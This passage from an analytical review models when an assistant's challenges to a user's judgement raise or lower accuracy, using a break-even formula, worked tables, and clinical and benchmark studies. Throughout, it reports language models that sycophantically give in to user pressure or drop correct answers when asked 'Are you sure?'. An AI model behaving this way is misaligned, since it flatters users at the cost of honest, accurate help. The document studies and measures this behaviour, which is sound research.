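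Even careful benchmarks can have this weakness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label strong challenges to valid claims "inappropriate pushback", but their main measure counts only inappropriate agreement. The claims they prepared for their test set were all invalid, contested or impossible to verify. A model that challenged every claim would have had an inappropriate agreement rate of zero, the best possible result.

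A sound test should include users who are right, but it also has to separate pressure from evidence, as Ma and colleagues do. Some of the evidence should be misleading, because otherwise a gullible model will look open-minded. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad add that a model's change of mind should be judged reasonable or not by the support for it at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported guess is sometimes right.

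The wording of users' objections needs as much care. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark that had compared objections made before and after a model's answer. Some of the objections made before the answer named an alternative, while those made after it didn't. Naming an alternative increased how often models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both kinds of objection named an alternative, the difference that SycEval had attributed to timing reversed in three of five comparisons. Moving an instruction about the format of the reply also changed how often some models gave in. Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each question, because a model that gives in a fifth of the time will seem never to do so if a test checks only its most likely reply.

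For the doctor with the breathless patient, a test could use pairs of records that differ only in the findings that separate heart failure from a clot. The model would reason through each case and make a diagnosis before seeing the doctor's opinion. A simulated doctor would then propose heart failure for both patients in the same words, so she would be right about one and wrong about the other. In other runs, she would propose a clot for both. Sometimes she would just repeat her view, and sometimes she would add a genuine or misleading finding, such as a swollen left leg. A contrarian model would object equally often whether she was right or wrong, and a sycophantic model would rarely object in either case.

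## When a challenge does more good than harm: a calculation

The same challenge can help one group of users and harm another, even if both respond to it in the same way, if the groups differ in how often they are right to begin with. A short formula gives the initial accuracy at which the harm starts to outweigh the benefit. A few more terms extend it to assistants that choose when to challenge, errors that differ in seriousness, and users who stop listening.

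### Challenging everyone

Let *p* be the chance that a user's first judgement is right, *c* the correction rate and *b* the backfire rate. If an assistant challenges everyone, it corrects a share *c* of the wrong judgements and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. Accuracy therefore changes by

(1 − *p*)*c* − *pb*.

This is positive when *c* is greater than *p*(*b* + *c*), so challenging everyone raises accuracy only if

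*p* < *c*/(*b* + *c*).

Suppose a challenge has a 0.4 probability (*c*) of correcting a wrong judgement and a 0.1 probability (*b*) of spoiling a right one. The break-even accuracy is 0.8, so the challenge would lower the accuracy of a doctor who is right nine times in ten, even though it is four times as likely to correct a wrong judgement as to spoil a right one.

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of *c* to *b*. A more forceful challenge that doubled both rates would double the gain or loss, but it wouldn't change a loss into a gain or a gain into a loss. The two rates may be hard to change separately, at least in language models, where Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy and useful updating tend to rise and fall together.

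Lee applies the same formula to language models asked "Are you sure?" On a set of science questions, OLMo-2-7B was initially right 76.6% of the time, just above its break-even point of 74.2%, and the question lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points (95% confidence interval, a loss of 4.8 to a gain of 2.4). Qwen3-4B was initially right 85.9% of the time but still gained from the question, because it abandoned right answers so rarely that its break-even point was 93.2%.

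When *p*, *c* and *b* all come from the same people, the condition only restates whether corrections outnumbered backfires. It becomes useful when a designer takes *c* and *b* from one study to predict how challenges would affect users who are right more or less often. That prediction can fail because more accurate users may also be better at recognising a bad challenge.

### Adding selection

Now suppose the assistant challenges a share *s* of wrong judgements and a share *f* of right ones. The change in accuracy becomes

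(1 − *p*)*sc* − *pfb*,

which is positive when

*p*/(1 − *p*) < (*c*/*b*) × (*s*/*f*).

The left side is the odds that the user is right. On the right side, *c*/*b* reflects how well users tell good challenges from bad ones, and *s*/*f* reflects how well the assistant chooses when to challenge. For a reflexively contrarian assistant, *s* equals *f*, so its break-even point is the same as if it challenged everyone, however rarely it challenges.

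The table covers 1,000 cases with *c* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1. The selective assistant challenges 70% of wrong judgements and 10% of right ones.

| First judgements right | Who is challenged | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Everyone | 40 | 90 | −50 |
| 90% | Selected users | 28 | 9 | +19 |
| 50% | Everyone | 200 | 50 | +150 |
| 50% | Selected users | 140 | 5 | +135 |

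Challenging selectively always misses some corrections but avoids some backfires. When 90% of users are right, it misses 12 corrections and avoids 81 backfires. When only half are right, it misses 60 corrections and avoids 45 backfires, so challenging everyone does better. At these rates, the two policies tie when about 57% of first judgements are right.

The benefit comes from choosing whom to challenge, not from challenging less often. At 90% accuracy, the selective assistant makes 160 challenges, and 90 of them go to people who are right. An assistant that made 160 challenges at random would correct about 6 wrong judgements and spoil about 14 right ones.

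Signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, distinguishes how well a detector can tell signal from noise from how much evidence it needs before it raises an alarm, which is its threshold. A designer who lowers the threshold raises both the hit rate, *s*, and the false-alarm rate, *f*. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, as the theory usually assumes, an assistant that can achieve *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1 could also run at *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3.

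With that lower threshold, the assistant would gain 165 correct answers when half of users are right, more than either policy in the table. When 90% are right, it would gain only 9 instead of 19. So if users are often wrong, the designer should lower the threshold rather than give up on selection.

The same reasoning applies to a single case. If the evidence suggests a chance *q* that the user is wrong, a challenge is worth making when *q* is greater than *b*/(*b* + *c*). That threshold is 0.2 in this example, so a challenge can be worth making even when the user is probably right.

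### How selective real systems are

Good selection is hard. Lee tried steering a model to keep its answer only where a classifier predicted the answer was right. A perfect classifier would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points. The actual classifier ranked a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time, but it raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was 1.0 point out of a possible 1.5. The models were not allowed to reason before answering, so these tests may understate what selection could do.

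AI Consult's warnings give a rough idea of selectivity in a clinic. By Korom and colleagues' figures, 46.2% of diagnoses that ended in red contained an error, compared with about 29% to 35% of diagnoses overall. Dividing the odds of an error after a red rating by the overall odds gives an *s*/*f* of about 2. This is lower than the selective assistant's ratio of 7 in the worked example, though the real warnings were probably more selective when they first appeared. In visits where the tool rated the diagnosis red at least once, clinicians who could see its warnings made 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors than those who could not, compared with 16.0% fewer across all visits.

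An assistant could also decide when to challenge based on the user's confidence. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a keynote by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists, in which AI assistance did not improve average accuracy. According to the report, the radiologist and AI together performed best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while unsure AI advice made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed showing clinicians the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

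This would spare many confident, correct doctors an interruption. But a doctor who has anchored on heart failure may feel sure of it, so the rule could lower *s* for the errors that most need a challenge. It would also fail with users who, like Lambe's students, don't know when they are wrong.

### Students who reflected and physicians who saw an AI's answer

Lambe and colleagues counted corrections and backfires among students who filled in a reflection table, so we can apply the formula to their results. In the group asked for two alternatives, 55 students each diagnosed four cases, giving 220 diagnoses. Since 49% of their first impressions were right, about 108 were right and 112 wrong. The students corrected 16 of the wrong ones and abandoned 26 of the right ones, so *c* is roughly 0.14 and *b* roughly 0.24. The break-even point is about 0.37, below their initial accuracy of 0.49, so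 we would expect the exercise to lower their accuracy.

These rates are approximate. The 108 and 112 are reconstructed from a rounded average, and the published tables do not fully agree. A net loss of 10 diagnoses out of 220 is 4.5 percentage points, but reported accuracy fell by 7 points, from 49% to 42%. The figures for the group asked for six alternatives don't match either. Missing answers may explain part of both gaps. The 70 changed diagnoses were 17% of cases, which implies about 410 cases in the two groups, but 112 students with four cases each would have produced 448.

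The differences in final accuracy between Lambe's groups were not statistically significant. The split of 16 corrections to 26 backfires is only weak evidence of harm, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six if the two were equally likely. A break-even point of 0.37 also doesn't mean that reflection would help students who start at 30%, since weaker students would probably correct fewer of their mistakes.

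Chanda and colleagues published all the counts needed for the formula. The physicians in their study had a correction rate of 0.51 and a backfire rate of 0.044, which gives a break-even point of 0.92, well above their initial accuracy of 0.71.

Much of this margin came from the AI seldom contradicting a right answer. If it had contradicted all 521 right answers and the physicians had given way at the same rate as when it did disagree (35%), they would have changed about 185 right answers to wrong ones while still correcting 110 wrong ones. Accuracy would have fallen by about 10 points instead of rising by 12.

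The 35% comes from only 48 decisions, and its confidence interval is compatible with anything from almost no change to a loss of about 20 points. Those questions may also have been unusually hard, and physicians would soon learn to distrust an AI that contradicted everything. Still, a designer should not assume that a selective system's low backfire rate would hold for a system that challenges everybody.

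The backfire rate also depends on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues studied how AI advice affected pathologists' judgements of whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In 560 assessments, the advice led to 29 corrections and 38 backfires, a net loss of 9 that could easily be due to chance. The 7% they report is 38 divided by all 560 assessments. The formula uses the backfire rate among only the assessments that were right at first, which would be higher.

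### Unequal harms, time and lost trust

So far, each spoiled judgement has cancelled one correction, but the two may not matter equally. Let *h* be the harm of spoiling a right judgement, measured against the benefit of correcting a wrong one. The average benefit per case, before counting time, is then

*G* = (1 − *p*)*sc* − *pfbh*.

Errors that the assistant fails to challenge do not need a separate term, because they already reduce *s* and therefore the number of corrections.

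The breathless patients show how much *h* can matter. Doctors who passed over embolism were right about 99 times in 100. At the worked example's rates, challenging them at 1,000 visits would lead to 4 corrections and 99 needless changes of mind. If the assistant instead challenged doctors only when warning signs were present, and these appeared in every patient with a clot and 40% of the others, there would still be 4 corrections but about 40 needless changes. That could be worthwhile if missing a clot does more than ten times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, which is plausible for a potentially fatal condition. It would be harder to justify if doctors also stopped treating the heart failure.

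Changes can also differ in size. In Everett and colleagues' trial, about four times as many scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose as fell after clinicians read the AI's second opinion. Many of the improvements were worth several points, so the ratio of points gained to points lost was higher, at nearly eight to one (102 to 13).

Challenges also take time, even when the user dismisses them. Let *k* be the cost of one challenge, again measured against the benefit of a correction. The number of challenges per case is

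*N* = (1 − *p*)*s* + *pf*,

so the net benefit is *G* − *kN*. If a challenge takes a minute, setting *k* at 0.01 means that a correction is worth 100 minutes of the user's time. Korom and colleagues found some evidence that the time cost depends on how much feedback clinicians have to deal with. Visits with few automatic checks took about as long with AI Consult as without it, and the gap widened as the number of checks grew.

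Finally, false alarms can make users stop listening. A simple way to include this is to multiply *G* by a factor *r*, the share of challenges that users still take seriously, and let it fall as false alarms increase:

*r* = 1 − *λpf*,

where *λ* sets how quickly false alarms erode trust. The full expression is *rG* − *kN*. A user who ignores a challenge is neither corrected nor misled by it, so lost trust shrinks both effects, but the interruption still takes time.

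The next table adds these harms one at a time to the 1,000 cases in which 90% of first judgements are right. The values of *h*, *k* and *λ* are invented, and the results are in units of one correction.

| Assumption added | Challenge everyone | Selective challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of error equally harmful | −50 | +19 |
| Spoiling a right judgement does a tenth of the harm (*h* = 0.1) | +31 | +27 |
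| Each challenge costs a hundredth of a correction (*k* = 0.01) | +21 | +26 |
| False alarms erode trust (*λ* = 0.5) | +7 | +24 |

If a needless change of mind does little harm, challenging everyone looks slightly better than selection. Once time is counted, selection does better, because it requires 160 challenges rather than 1,000. Lost trust widens the gap, since users who face constant false alarms take only 55% of challenges seriously, compared with 95.5% under selection. The result would be worse still if users became less willing to accept good challenges but were just as easily unsettled by bad ones.

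Little evidence is available for choosing a value of *λ*. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that sometimes did more or less than the user wanted, such as carrying out a task when the user had wanted only a suggestion. When one such misstep followed a well-judged intervention, average trust fell by 1.86 points, even though the agent did the task equally well. In longer sequences, trust recovered when the agent's behaviour improved, but the researchers conclude that trust can be easier to lose than to rebuild. These missteps were not false alarms, so the formula can't use their effect on trust directly. The findings do suggest that the order of events matters, which a fixed *r* ignores.

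Averages can also hide users who have stopped paying attention. Most of Penda's clinicians left fewer warnings unresolved during the campaign to promote AI Consult. Among those who left the most, the share left unresolved began to rise again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were generally disengaged. Rajpurkar similarly warned that giving all physicians AI assistance could help some and harm others.

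### What the earlier studies measured

None of the earlier studies measured everything in the full expression.

| Study | What it measured | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mussweiler and colleagues | How far arguments moved price estimates | First estimates, so neither *c* nor *b* |
| Lambe and colleagues | Initial accuracy, corrections and backfires | Exact denominators, time per case |
| Kämmer and colleagues | Final accuracy, time and confidence | First diagnoses, so neither *c* nor *b* |
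| Everett and colleagues | Rises and falls in score, time and attitudes | Whether each diagnosis became right or wrong |
| Chanda and colleagues | *p*, *c*, *b* and how often the AI contradicted right answers | A group that reconsidered without AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | Average score with and without the nudge | Separate effects on good and bad advice |
| Hall and Hart | Enjoyment, felt learning and engagement | Accuracy |
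| Korom and colleagues | Remaining errors, time and error rates by colour | Whether first diagnoses were right, so neither *c* nor *b* |
| Ma and colleagues | How often models yielded to pressure and updated on evidence | The effect of the same challenge on right and wrong answers |

Some rates in the table should not go into the formula, even though they look suitable. Ma's two rates come from different kinds of challenge, one using pressure and the other evidence. Chanda's rates include any changes that physicians would have made anyway on a second look, such as the six right answers they dropped even though the AI agreed.

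Measuring *c* among experts is also difficult because they make few mistakes. In 200 cases with 90% initial accuracy, only 20 first judgements would be wrong. If a challenge corrected 8 of them, the estimate of *c* would be 0.4, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.6. Researchers can estimate *c* more precisely by choosing cases that experts often get wrong, as many of these studies did. They would then need to take *p* from ordinary practice and check that experts respond to challenges there as they do on the hard cases.
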